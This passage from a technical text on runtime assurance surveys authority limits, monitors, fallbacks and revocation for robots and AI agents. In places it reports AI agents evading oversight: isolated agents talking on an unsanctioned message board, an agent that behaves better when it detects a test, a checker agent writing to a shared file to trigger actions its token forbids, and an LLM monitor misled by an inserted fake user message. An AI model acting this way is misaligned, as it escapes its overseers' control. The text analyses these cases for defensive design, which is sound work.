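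### When neither allocation is stricter

Software can enforce attenuation only if it can check whether one scope lies inside another. Spending limits are easy to compare, but for data someone has to define the relationship, for example by arranging records in folders so that access to a folder includes everything below it.

Even with such definitions, some allocations cannot be ranked by permissiveness. For example, allocation X lets an agent spend up to €3,000 and read the supplier catalogue. Allocation Y lets it spend only up to €500 but read both the catalogue and the maintenance records. Each permits something the other forbids. Shajari writes A ⪯ B when A is no more permissive than B in any respect, and A ∥ B when neither is contained in the other, so X ∥ Y.

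A single trust score cannot determine an agent's authority. It places all agents on one scale, but good results in reading repair histories are no evidence that an agent should handle more money.

Moving from X to Y also needs care. It lowers the spending limit but adds access to the maintenance records, so anyone who checks only the limit would mistake it for a reduction. In Shajari's model, a policy can require fresh evidence for any change that permits even one previously forbidden request. Under such a policy, the move needs evidence about how the agent handles maintenance records. If the grant message arrives before the withdrawal message, the agent briefly has both the €3,000 limit and access to the maintenance records, a combination that nobody approved. A controller should withdraw first, which leaves the agent with the overlap of €500 and the catalogue until the grant arrives.

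### Tie authority to evidence and number each change

Attenuation controls how authority passes between agents, but it doesn't check whether the reasons for granting that authority still hold. Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), which Shajari published in November 2026, recalculates authority when those reasons change.

The owner, or *principal*, declares the ceiling. Evidence that is both valid and still applicable supports claims, such as that the agent can trade safely without supervision. A policy then converts those claims into effective authority:

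effective authority = F(ceiling, current state, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy) ⪯ ceiling

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence is especially useful for agents that learn. Suppose a trading agent rewrites its own memory and skills, turning version 17 of its harness into version 18. The tests of version 17 are still valid, but they may not apply to version 18. The agent may therefore have to give up live trading until someone tests it again, even if it has become more capable.

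#### A queued trade

ACCA numbers each state of an agent's effective authority. This number, the *authority epoch*, rises by one with any change to that authority and otherwise stays the same. Every approved action carries the number of the epoch in which it was approved.

In Shajari's example, an order receives approval under epoch 41 and then waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that relies on the old approval could execute a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. A gateway that compares epochs rejects the order, and the agent can proceed only with a complete new authorisation under epoch 42, if the policy allows another attempt. Nobody edited the policy, so a system that reacts only to policy edits would have let the order through.

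The prototype keeps one epoch for all of an agent's authority. If the agent loses access to some research data, the gateway also rejects a queued trade unrelated to those data. This causes needless delay but errs on the side of safety.

An approval can also lapse while the agent's authority stays the same. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer withdraws approval for one order of $8,000. The epoch does not change, so the gateway needs another way to detect the withdrawal. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not include it.

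#### What the tests covered

Shajari tested ACCA in one domain, trading, with a simulated broker.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent requests a kind of trade that the owner never listed | Refused before reaching the broker |
| A different model replaces the one that underwent evaluation | Authority shrinks |
| Market moves outside the evaluated conditions, then returns | Order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; both recover |
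| Two policies respond to the same change | One allows $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Dashboard changes its colour theme | Authority and epoch stay the same |
| Agent presents an epoch 1 approval during epoch 2 | Refused, with no call to the broker |

The prototype behaved as designed in the chosen cases, but these were regression tests by the method's developer, not attempts by outsiders to break it. The last test presented the old approval directly to the gateway, without a queue, and no test covered delegation between agents. Recalculating authority took under four microseconds on average, but that measurement used a separate security-operations configuration and excluded networks, databases and the model.

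With a real broker, authority could change after the gateway checks the epoch but before the broker accepts the order. To close this gap, the broker would have to cooperate, for instance by comparing the epoch and accepting the order in one indivisible step. Shajari describes such arrangements but did not test them. The epoch also does not reflect changes that no monitor has detected. An agent that can tell a test from real operation may behave better in the test, so even valid and applicable evidence could overstate its safety. Shajari acknowledges that the model does not account for this.

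A gateway is also useless if an agent can bypass it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a company's own design, in which tools accept an action only with a signed approval for exactly that action. On a single test machine, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But Fatmi also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's formula means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately. An assurer should ask for a fuller explanation, because the design is meant to ensure that no action can bypass the gateway.

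### How much to delegate

The methods so far enforce limits that somebody has already chosen. Two proposals from 2026 address how much an agent should delegate in a given situation.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes that a delegating agent split a task until somebody can verify the result of each piece, then choose an agent for each piece by its skills, cost and reputation. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they receive access only for the immediate task, with a person's prior approval if necessary.

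Tomašev and colleagues also adopt attenuation and add *meta-permissions*, which limit the permissions an agent may grant to others. These are useful because an agent can be good at a task but a poor judge of other agents. In the example, the buyer might be allowed to place orders but not to authorise others to do so. If an agent's reputation falls suddenly or a detector flags its behaviour, the system cancels active tokens throughout the chain.

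The proposal relies on checkable results and meaningful reputations. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They offer a framework for future protocols, without proofs or experiments, so an assurer can use it as a source of requirements but not as evidence that a system meets them.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, April 2026) uses a number α to describe how much decision authority a sub-agent receives. At α = 0 the sub-agent only makes recommendations, and at α = 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a baseline action. Blending makes sense for dividing money among shares, but not for all-or-nothing actions such as deleting a file.

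A neural network learns a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each situation. The system then looks for the delegation policy that minimises

λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss

while keeping the probability of a safe decision at or above 1 − δ. Sun's planned experiments set δ at 0.05. An agent that delegates 1,000 times a day could then make 50 unsafe decisions a day and still satisfy the constraint. That might be tolerable for choosing practice questions for pupils, but not for changing a brake controller.

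One of Sun's three theoretical results is that a higher λ never makes the policy less safe, but the proof assumes almost the same thing, that a higher λ never increases the safety loss of the best policy. Another is that the search for a policy converges at a predictable rate if the loss function is strongly convex, roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. Sun concedes that this condition may not hold for deep neural networks.

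The remaining result divides accountability among the agents in a delegation chain. Suppose the planner delegates to the buyer with α = 0.8, and the buyer delegates to the checker with α = 0.5. By Sun's formula, the buyer's share is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the checker's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8 because the formula omits the 0.2 that the planner kept. Adding the planner's share brings the total to 1.

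Sun also proves an upper bound on any one agent's share, which is 0.96 in this example. A tighter bound of 0.8 is easier to obtain, because every share includes the first α as a factor. These shares describe how the system distributed decisions, and a court or regulator need not assign blame in the same proportions.

The paper gives detailed plans for experiments in intensive care, share trading and education but reports no results. The most useful part for an assurer may be the simplest, a fixed maximum that ordinary code imposes on α in high-risk situations. For example, α cannot exceed 0.70 when an intensive-care patient's severity score is above 20. An engineer can verify that cap without trusting the neural network, although clinicians still have to justify the numbers.

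### Identify the agents in a chain

A system must identify the agent making a request before it can check that agent's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* lists several mature standards that could help. For instance, OAuth Token Exchange can record on whose behalf a program is acting, and SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. It remains unclear whether such standards work together well enough to govern agents that nobody has reason to trust.

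The US standards agency, NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) on 5 February as a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

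NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST has also begun a series of articles, in which *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) explains why agents need a strong identity foundation and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers design principles. This work can guide a design, but it doesn't yet give an assessor requirements to test an agent against.

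Better identity standards would establish who made a request, but not whether it should be carried out. If a web page misleads the buyer into ordering 500 brakes, the buyer's identity on the order is still genuine.

### Accountability across organisations

Who can act when something goes wrong depends on who runs the agents. In an August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules the agents share.

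| Situation | What the warehouse operator can do about a faulty buying agent |
|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Inspect it, revoke its authority or shut it down |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Withdraw the authority it delegated, and use the agreed procedure to have the agent suspended |
| Agents meet in an open environment with no central authority | Withdraw the authority it delegated and stop dealing with the agent |

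The right-hand column applies the framework to the purchasing example. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify their situation before deployment and to recognise the limits of their control. An assurance case that relies on shutting down a faulty agent is therefore sound in the first row but needs an agreement with another company in the second. In the third row, the operator has to keep the harm acceptable even if the other agent keeps running.

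Contracts can cover part of the gap. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, each party is accountable to the one that delegated to it. If the checker approves the wrong brake, the operator claims compensation from the buyer, which then claims it from the checker. This becomes impractical in long chains, because the person at the start cannot examine every agent further down.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software cannot pay damages, so in practice a company has to take on any liability the agent accepts. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against placing a person in the chain merely to take the blame, without enough control to affect the outcome.

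These arrangements all depend on knowing which agents influence one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents in one evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The actual delegation structure may therefore differ from the one engineers designed.

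Tokens alone do not prevent this. The checker has no right to delegate, but if it can write to a file that the planner reads, it can use the file to request actions that the checker's own token forbids. The planner would then act with its own valid authority, and every signature in the chain would be correct. An assurer should therefore look for every place where one agent can write and another can read, including shared files, logs and message boards, and add each of them to the control structure before analysing the hazards.

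## Monitor the conditions on which authority rests

When a system's authority depends on conditions such as a dry floor, runtime monitors have to detect when a condition no longer holds. An assurer should first check what these monitors measure.

| What to watch | Warehouse robot | Buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Speed, distance to the nearest person | Money spent, orders outstanding |
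| Assumptions behind the grant | Dry floor, a light beam at every entrance | The robot still needs the part |
| Health of the agent | Commands arrive on time and the wheels obey them | Same model and tools as in the evaluation |
| The monitor itself | Beams and radio pass their self-tests | The log receives every action |

A NASA project with a fleet of mapping rovers shows how engineers can turn such a list into software. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues write each requirement in restricted English, which tools translate into logic and then into monitoring code. For example, if the quality rating of a rover's position becomes critical, the rating must recover within one second. After a command to move forward, the rover must soon start moving forward. If it doesn't, the motor current helps distinguish a broken motor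 from wheels spinning in dust. The team also initially assumed that its filters would catch 99% of large position errors. Monitoring during operation can test that figure.

One of the project's two monitoring programs runs only once a second. It could therefore detect a breach of a one-second limit almost a second late, so an assurer should compare how often each monitor runs with the deadline it checks.

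### An unverified controller with a verified fallback

A monitor that only raises an alarm relies on someone to respond. In the *Simplex architecture*, the alarm transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and the aerospace version to Sha in 2001. Aviation engineers now usually call the approach *runtime assurance*.

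1. A complex controller, perhaps a learned one that nobody can fully verify, drives the robot.
2. An *input manager* checks the sensor data, discards impossible values and compares related measurements.
3. A *safety monitor* compares the robot's behaviour with a threshold.
4. If the robot crosses the threshold, the monitor orders a switch to take commands from the *recovery function*, a verified fallback that brakes.
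5. When the robot is back within the threshold, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

The complex controller keeps its capability throughout, but at step 4 it loses its authority over the motors.

These components come from ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The current edition was approved in July 2021, replacing one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. The committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, but it may also apply to crewed ones, and a person can serve as either the complex controller or the fallback. Only the monitor may control the switch, which must pass on commands from exactly one source at all times. An aircraft may contain several such systems if they do not compete to control the same output. The standard therefore does not specify which leader's commands a truck should follow when it belongs to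 two groups at once.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the complex controller's job would otherwise demand. If a failure of that job could be catastrophic, all three need the highest level. The approach saves effort because these three parts are simple and because developers can upgrade the complex controller later with few changes to the approval. ASTM warns designers not to use the approach to make up for a badly designed controller.

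### The last moment at which the fallback works

The switch has to activate the fallback while the fallback can still keep the robot in a safe state. The fallback cannot do this from every safe state. For example, a robot moving at full speed half a metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the monitor checks the state every T seconds, and the fallback takes control δ seconds after a failed check. The complex controller may keep control in state x only if

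Reach(x, T + δ) ⊆ R

Here Reach(x, T + δ) contains every state the robot could enter during the next T + δ seconds, whatever the complex controller commands. If a check passes, the robot stays in R for at least that long. The next check comes after T seconds, and if that check fails, the fallback takes over δ seconds later, while the robot is still in R. The argument holds only if the first check passes, the fallback works, and the engineers have calculated both sets correctly.

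For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle, the condition becomes a formula for distance. Let v be the speed, b the braking deceleration, a the greatest acceleration the complex controller could command, and Δ = T + δ. The controller may keep control while the distance to the obstacle is greater than

vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / 2b

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, with maximum acceleration a = 0.5 and braking deceleration b = 1 metre per second squared. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes act 0.3 seconds after a failed check. In those 0.4 seconds the robot could travel 0.64 metres and reach 1.7 metres per second. It would then need another 1.45 metres to stop, so the monitor must act with about 2.09 metres remaining. A designer who counted only the braking distance from 1.5 metres per second would choose 1.13 metres, almost a metre too little.

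If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 3.36 metres before the robot stops, and the required distance rises to about 5.4 metres. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 3.53 metres for a stationary obstacle. A monitor that still assumes a dry floor would act 1.4 metres too late, even if it measured speed and distance perfectly.

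### Where monitors and fallbacks run out

ASTM asks designers to calculate where the protection works at all. If D_R1, D_R2 and so on are the operating conditions in which each fallback works, and D_M1, D_M2 and so on are those in which each monitor works, the coverage is

(D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

The complex controller may operate only where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. This excludes a corner where racks block the sensors, even if the brakes are perfect, and a steep ramp where the sensors work but the brakes can't hold the load. However, the formula would allow a place where the only working monitor triggers the wrong fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable fallback.

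Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, gives two cases that show how hard the calculation is outside a warehouse. In one, an automated car follows another at a safe distance until the car in front swerves around a broken-down truck. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 71 metres to stop. The monitor calculates R for the car in front, and a gap of 40 metres is ample if that car brakes equally hard. But the automated car cannot stop in time if the swerve reveals the stationary truck 50 metres ahead.

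In Wolf's other case, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope brakes for an obstacle that has just come into view. This fallback makes the vehicle slide, and it could roll over, so hitting the obstacle might do less harm.

Wolf argues that engineers cannot solve this by adding special cases, because any specification will be incomplete, and that vehicles should use dynamic risk assessment instead. But if that assessment determines when to switch, it becomes part of the monitor and needs the same assurance as the rest of it.

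### A fallback that takes control from the pilot

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system of this kind in which the unverified controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents F-16 pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance after they lose consciousness under high acceleration. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

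*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a system designed to keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares this with the ground ahead. It also models the recovery, which is a roll to wings-level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the autopilot performs it and then returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft has avoided the threat.

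The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a mistaken recovery could cause a crash and pilots can switch the system off if it annoys them. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the documentation for an open-source version, explains that the system inhibits itself if it cannot verify the aircraft's orientation data.

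If the aisle monitor loses its data, the warehouse robot should lose its authority, because otherwise an unverified controller would stay in charge near people. Auto GCAS can use the opposite default and leave the pilot in control when it loses its data, because the pilot is usually alert and competent. An assurer should therefore ask who holds authority when the monitor cannot give a result.

#### Nuisance activations

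Earlier designers judged nuisance by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety to show whether they had acted sooner or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues report that a recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. That margin has to cover all the errors in the map, the navigation and the model of the recovery. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 150 metres in 1.5 seconds.

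Small civil aircraft cannot climb like a fighter but can turn tightly, so their versions also include climbing turns to the left and right. The monitor can then wait until the last of the three manoeuvres is about to become impossible. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested such a system for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, its protection rate was 98.5%. They then applied the system to recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, and over 30% of the flights contained at least one unnecessary activation. Many occurred near airports, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. A developer who reported only the protection rate would have hidden these unnecessary activations, which made the system unusable.

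#### Documented saves

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither total is dated, so Lockheed Martin's may include one later save. Counting saves also requires judgement about whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The F-22 has a different version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* reported that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 saves and Lockheed Martin counted one.

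Even the lower totals are strong evidence that a machine can take authority from a person for a few seconds and do good. They don't measure whether pilots take more risks because they have the system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots' trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. The researchers warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. Two arrows on the pilot's display converge as a recovery approaches, and a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground.

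### When an action has no fallback

Auto GCAS can wait because a recovery is available until the last moment. A software agent often has no such recovery, because switching to a safer controller does not undo the damage once the agent has sent a payment or published a password. The system therefore has to check the conditions before the agent acts, and someone must decide how to combine the results of several checks.

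Zabolotnii proposed the *Runtime Assurance Contract* for this purpose in September 2026, in *Trust Is Not a Score*. The contract defines the agent's limits, which components may do which tasks, what evidence to record, who reviews decisions and what happens after a failure. It also lists mandatory checks, or *gates*. Typical gates ask whether the action is within limits, whether the information behind it is fresh and traceable, and whether a qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline. The agent may act only if

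(next step = act) ∧ (g₁ = 1) ∧ (g₂ = 1) ∧ … ∧ (gₙ = 1)

A gate whose result is unknown counts as failed, and high confidence does not override a failed gate. A learned component can supply evidence but cannot authorise a consequential action. If no reviewer is available, the system defers the action or stops.

The alternative is a weighted risk score. Each warning signal mᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent may act if

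w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ < τ

Zabolotnii took example settings from a vendor's introductory documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold τ of 0.6. With these settings, no single signal can stop an action, even at its maximum. The two signals with the lowest weights together reach only 0.55, so an action that triggers both also goes ahead.

#### The strict rule against the score

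Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path that leads outside the permitted folder. Of the 87 faulty cases, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent for human review. Another baseline checked only the declared path and the format of the change.

| Rule | Wrongly admitted, of 63 to block | Admitted without review, of 24 | Harmless changes refused, of 87 |
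|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Declared path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The strict rule's zeros overstate its performance, because it admitted 7 of the 24 review cases on the first run, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and reran the same cases. The tuned score made the same decisions as the strict rule in both runs, so the comparison does not show that scores are always worse.

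Zabolotnii proves that the two rules agree on every case exactly when τ is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes that all weights and the threshold τ are positive, each signal is either 0 or 1, both rules use the same detectors, and every signal occurs alone in at least one case. If τ is that low, any one signal is enough to refuse the action, just as one failed gate is under the strict rule. If τ is higher than some weight, the case with only that signal passes the score but fails the strict rule. With the example weights, the rules agree only if τ is 0.25 or less. Even then, a later change to one weight could break the equivalence without anybody noticing.

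#### Hazards that no detector finds

A test on 124 new cases gave a more sobering result. The AI model that wrote them came from a different company than the model that had helped build the test. It worked from the declared policy and a public description of the gates, without access to the detectors. Neither the strict rule nor the tuned score could refuse a hazard that no detector had reported, and each admitted 35 of the 79 faulty cases. Some of the 35 were disputable, such as obviously fake passwords that the scanner ignores by design. After Zabolotnii reviewed them all, the count fell to 16 of 62, or about a quarter. The 16 included passwords embedded in web addresses and several ways of switching off a test suite.

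In a separate test using 18 hand-written sequences of changing conditions, the full contract made the expected decision in all 18, while a version that checked only the current gates did so in 12. This is partly because the full contract cancels an old approval if the action, rules or information have changed since the review. In 24 further simulated episodes, the contract and a conventional approval system with the same features both matched every label that two AI judges had assigned, so a team whose system already has these features gains little by replacing it.

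All these cases were synthetic. The study didn't measure how often deployed agents make such mistakes or how much delay the gates would cause.

### False alarms

Strict rules can block harmless actions. If every action must pass ten independent gates, and each gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they will block almost 10% of them. The operator may then loosen the gates or switch them off, as pilots did with older ground-proximity warnings.

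A better remedy is to combine signals within a gate. Two cameras and a laser scanner provide evidence of whether a person is in the aisle, so it makes sense to weigh their readings together. Whether the brakes work is a different condition, and a clear view of the aisle can't compensate for failed brakes. An assurer can test a proposed score by asking whether a good value in one term makes a bad value in another less dangerous. If it doesn't, the terms belong in separate gates.

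ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification. That rate should apply to realistic use, because the civil ground-avoidance system failed mainly around airports.

### Authority that flickers

The complex controller in the braking example can also lose and regain authority repeatedly. Suppose the monitor withdraws its control when the robot is 2.09 metres from an obstacle, and the robot keeps moving at 1.5 metres per second until the brakes act 0.3 seconds later. When the robot has slowed to 0.75 metres per second, it is 0.79 metres from the obstacle. The formula requires no more than that distance at that speed, so the complex controller qualifies for control again. The robot speeds up, and the monitor soon brakes again.

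Engineers call this *chattering*. Each intervention may be safe by itself, but the repeated jolts wear the brakes and could shift a load. Software agents have a similar problem. If every change of authority invalidates queued approvals, as in Shajari's epoch scheme, an agent whose limits change ten times a minute may never complete an order.

The usual solution is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for returning authority than for keeping it. The monitor might withdraw control at 2.09 metres but return it only after the path has been clear to 3 metres for two seconds. This doesn't weaken the protection, because the withdrawal threshold stays the same, but it keeps the robot out of service for longer, so the fallback has to remain safe during that time.

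### When to restore authority

The right condition for restoring authority depends on why the system withdrew it. The rules for the warehouse might look like this.

| Reason for withdrawal | Before authority returns |
|---|---|
| A person came too close | The path stays clear for a set time |
| Position data became unreliable | Fresh data pass the consistency checks for a set time |
| The controller issued a dangerous command | Someone finds the cause and approves its return |
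| The monitor or fallback failed | A technician repairs and tests it |

In the first two rows, the controller may have done nothing wrong, so returning authority automatically is reasonable. The third row is different because the fault may still be there when the danger has passed. Auto GCAS returns control at once even if the pilot caused the problem, but it keeps monitoring the aircraft, and there is usually nobody else to fly it.

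Some causes are unclear at first, so it helps to limit repeated attempts. The Runtime Assurance Contract gives each proposed action a *retry budget*. Each recoverable failure uses one attempt, and when none are left, the system can only ask a person, defer or stop. The warehouse could apply the same idea to a robot that loses its authority three times in an hour.

Returning control to the complex controller can also cause a sudden jump in commands, because the controller may have kept planning from the robot's expected position rather than its actual one while the fallback was driving. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful transients whenever the source of commands changes. The system should discard commands issued before the withdrawal and check that the monitor and fallback are ready to intervene again.

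### Monitors that share faults with what they watch

A monitor adds little if it fails at the same time as the controller. Wolf points out that the more sophisticated safety systems for vehicles rely on the vehicle's own perception, which is often unreliable. If a camera misses one person in 100, a monitor that uses the same camera still leaves one in 100 undetected. A monitor with a separate sensor that also misses one in 100 would leave one in 10,000 undetected, provided the two sensors' errors are independent.

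Auto GCAS does well in this respect because a pilot's disorientation does not affect the navigation system or the terrain map. The map has errors, but a pilot in clear weather can see a hill that is mapped in the wrong place.

Language models that monitor other agents are easier to mislead than simpler checks, because text that misleads the agent may also reach the monitor. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a model rated each action for danger and halted those scoring 3 or more out of 10. When testers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs it fell below the threshold. A check that reads only the action and its destination would not have been affected by the message, though it would be less able to judge unusual cases.

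People can introduce shared faults as well. A team that writes both the monitor and its tests is likely to overlook the same hazards in both, as Zabolotnii's results on the outside author's cases suggest. ASTM allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs, and an *arbitrator* that chooses between conflicting recommendations. All the monitors then depend on this one component, so it needs as much assurance as they do.

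## Revoke authority in time and leave someone safely in control

After a monitor detects a worker in the aisle, the robot can still drive until several other things have happened. A controller has to decide to revoke the permission and send the order, the robot's own electronics have to cut off drive commands, and the brakes have to stop the wheels. Revocation is in time only if

t_detection + t_decision + t_message + t_enforcement + t_response < t_harm

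where t_harm is the time until the earliest possible injury if nobody acts. Suppose the hypothetical warehouse robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when a worker enters the aisle 8 metres away and walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. They would meet after 2.58 seconds.

| Stage | What happens | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The light beams report a person | 0.05 s |
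| Decision | The controller revokes the permission | 0.05 s |
| Message | The order reaches the robot | 0.20 s |
| Enforcement | The robot blocks drive commands and applies the brakes | 0.20 s |
| Physical response | The robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared | 1.50 s |
| **Total** | | **2.00 s** |

The robot stops with about 2.9 metres to spare. Braking takes three-quarters of the time, so a lower speed limit would help much more than faster software. Each entry in the table has to be a worst case. A radio link that delivers most messages in 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second has to be entered as one second.

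A software agent may have no equivalent of braking. Once a supplier has accepted an order, revoking the buying agent's permission does not cancel it, so revocation has to take effect before the order is sent. A gateway should therefore check an agent's current authority at the moment of execution, as with Shajari's epochs.

### When the message does not arrive

If the radio loses the order and the controller repeats it one second later, the total rises to 3 seconds and the robot hits the worker. Requiring an acknowledgement does not solve this, because a missing one could mean either that the robot never received the order or that it stopped but its reply was lost. Repeating the order makes it more likely to arrive, unless the link is jammed.

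A lease expires unless it is renewed, so the robot loses its authority even if no revocation message arrives. In this example, the robot must begin braking within 1.44 seconds of the worker's entry. In the worst case, the controller sends a last renewal just before it decides to revoke, 0.1 seconds after the worker enters. The renewal takes up to 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the robot needs 0.2 seconds to apply its brakes after the lease ends. That leaves at most 0.94 seconds for the lease. A shorter lease would be safer for the worker but would stop the robot more often when renewals get lost.

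The best arrangement combines a revocation order, which acts quickly, with a lease, which ends the robot's authority even if the order gets lost. ETCS similarly combines orders to shorten a train's authority with timers. If the robot doesn't confirm that it has stopped, the controller must treat the aisle as occupied until the lease has expired and the robot has had time to brake.

Revoking authority immediately can cause harm. A robot that brakes hard while holding a pallet four metres up may drop it, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a collision. Halting a software agent halfway through a database update can leave half the records in a new format that other programs cannot read. When devices depend on each other, the order in which they lose authority also matters.

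### Leases inside leases

In laser tracheotomy, a surgeon uses a laser to cut the windpipe of an anaesthetised patient whose oxygen comes from a ventilator. The laser can ignite the windpipe if the oxygen concentration is high, so the ventilator has to pause first. If it pauses for too long, the patient suffocates. When the patient's blood oxygen falls, the ventilator needs to resume, but resuming before the laser is off could start a fire.

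Tan, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Guaranteeing Proper-Temporal-Embedding Safety Rules in Wireless CPS*, turned this case into a general pattern. Each device has a safe state and a risky one. For the ventilator, pausing is the risky state, and for the laser, firing is. The pattern has to satisfy two rules:

1. No device stays in its risky state longer than a fixed limit.
2. The risky periods are nested. The ventilator pauses before the laser fires and resumes after the laser stops, with a minimum gap at each end.

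Leases come from computing, where they keep copies of shared data consistent. Computer systems often combine them with checkpoints so that software can return to a saved state after a failure. Tan and colleagues point out that a dead patient or a burnt piece of wood cannot be restored this way, so the timing of the leases has to prevent the harm.

#### Who asks and who agrees

The pattern has three roles. The *supervisor* is the base station, which all messages pass through. The *initiator* (the paper's "Initializer") is the only device that may start the procedure, here the laser. The *participants* are the devices that must enter their risky states first, here only the ventilator.

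1. The initiator asks for permission. The supervisor proceeds only if it has been idle for a minimum time and an approval condition holds, such as sufficient oxygen in the patient's blood.
2. The supervisor offers a lease to the first participant, which accepts or refuses. It then goes on to the next participant.
3. When all of them have accepted, the supervisor approves the initiator's request.
4. Each device waits for a set *entry time*, then stays in its risky state for at most its *run time*.
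5. Each device then takes a fixed *exit time* to return to its safe state. It still counts as risky during this time.

The initiator can cancel at any time, and the supervisor can abort if the approval condition fails. In both cases the supervisor ends the leases in reverse order, starting with the initiator's. If the messages get lost, each device leaves its risky state when its own timer runs out.

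#### The seven timing conditions

Device 1 is the outermost and device N is the initiator. Device i has entry time Eᵢ, run time Rᵢ and exit time Xᵢ. W is the longest the supervisor waits for a reply, and Q is the longest the initiator waits for approval. The outermost lease lasts L = E₁ + R₁ + X₁. Aᵢ is the minimum gap between device i becoming risky and device i + 1 becoming risky, and Bᵢ is the minimum gap between device i + 1 becoming safe and device i becoming safe.

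In the laser case, the ventilator's times are 3, 35 and 6 seconds, and the laser's are 10, 20 and 1.5 seconds. W is 3 seconds and Q is 5 seconds. The required gaps are 3 seconds before firing and 1.5 seconds after.

| | Condition | In words | Laser case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All configured times > 0 | No timer is missing or set to zero | Satisfied |
| 2 | L > N × W | The outermost lease outlasts the waits for all replies | 44 > 6 |
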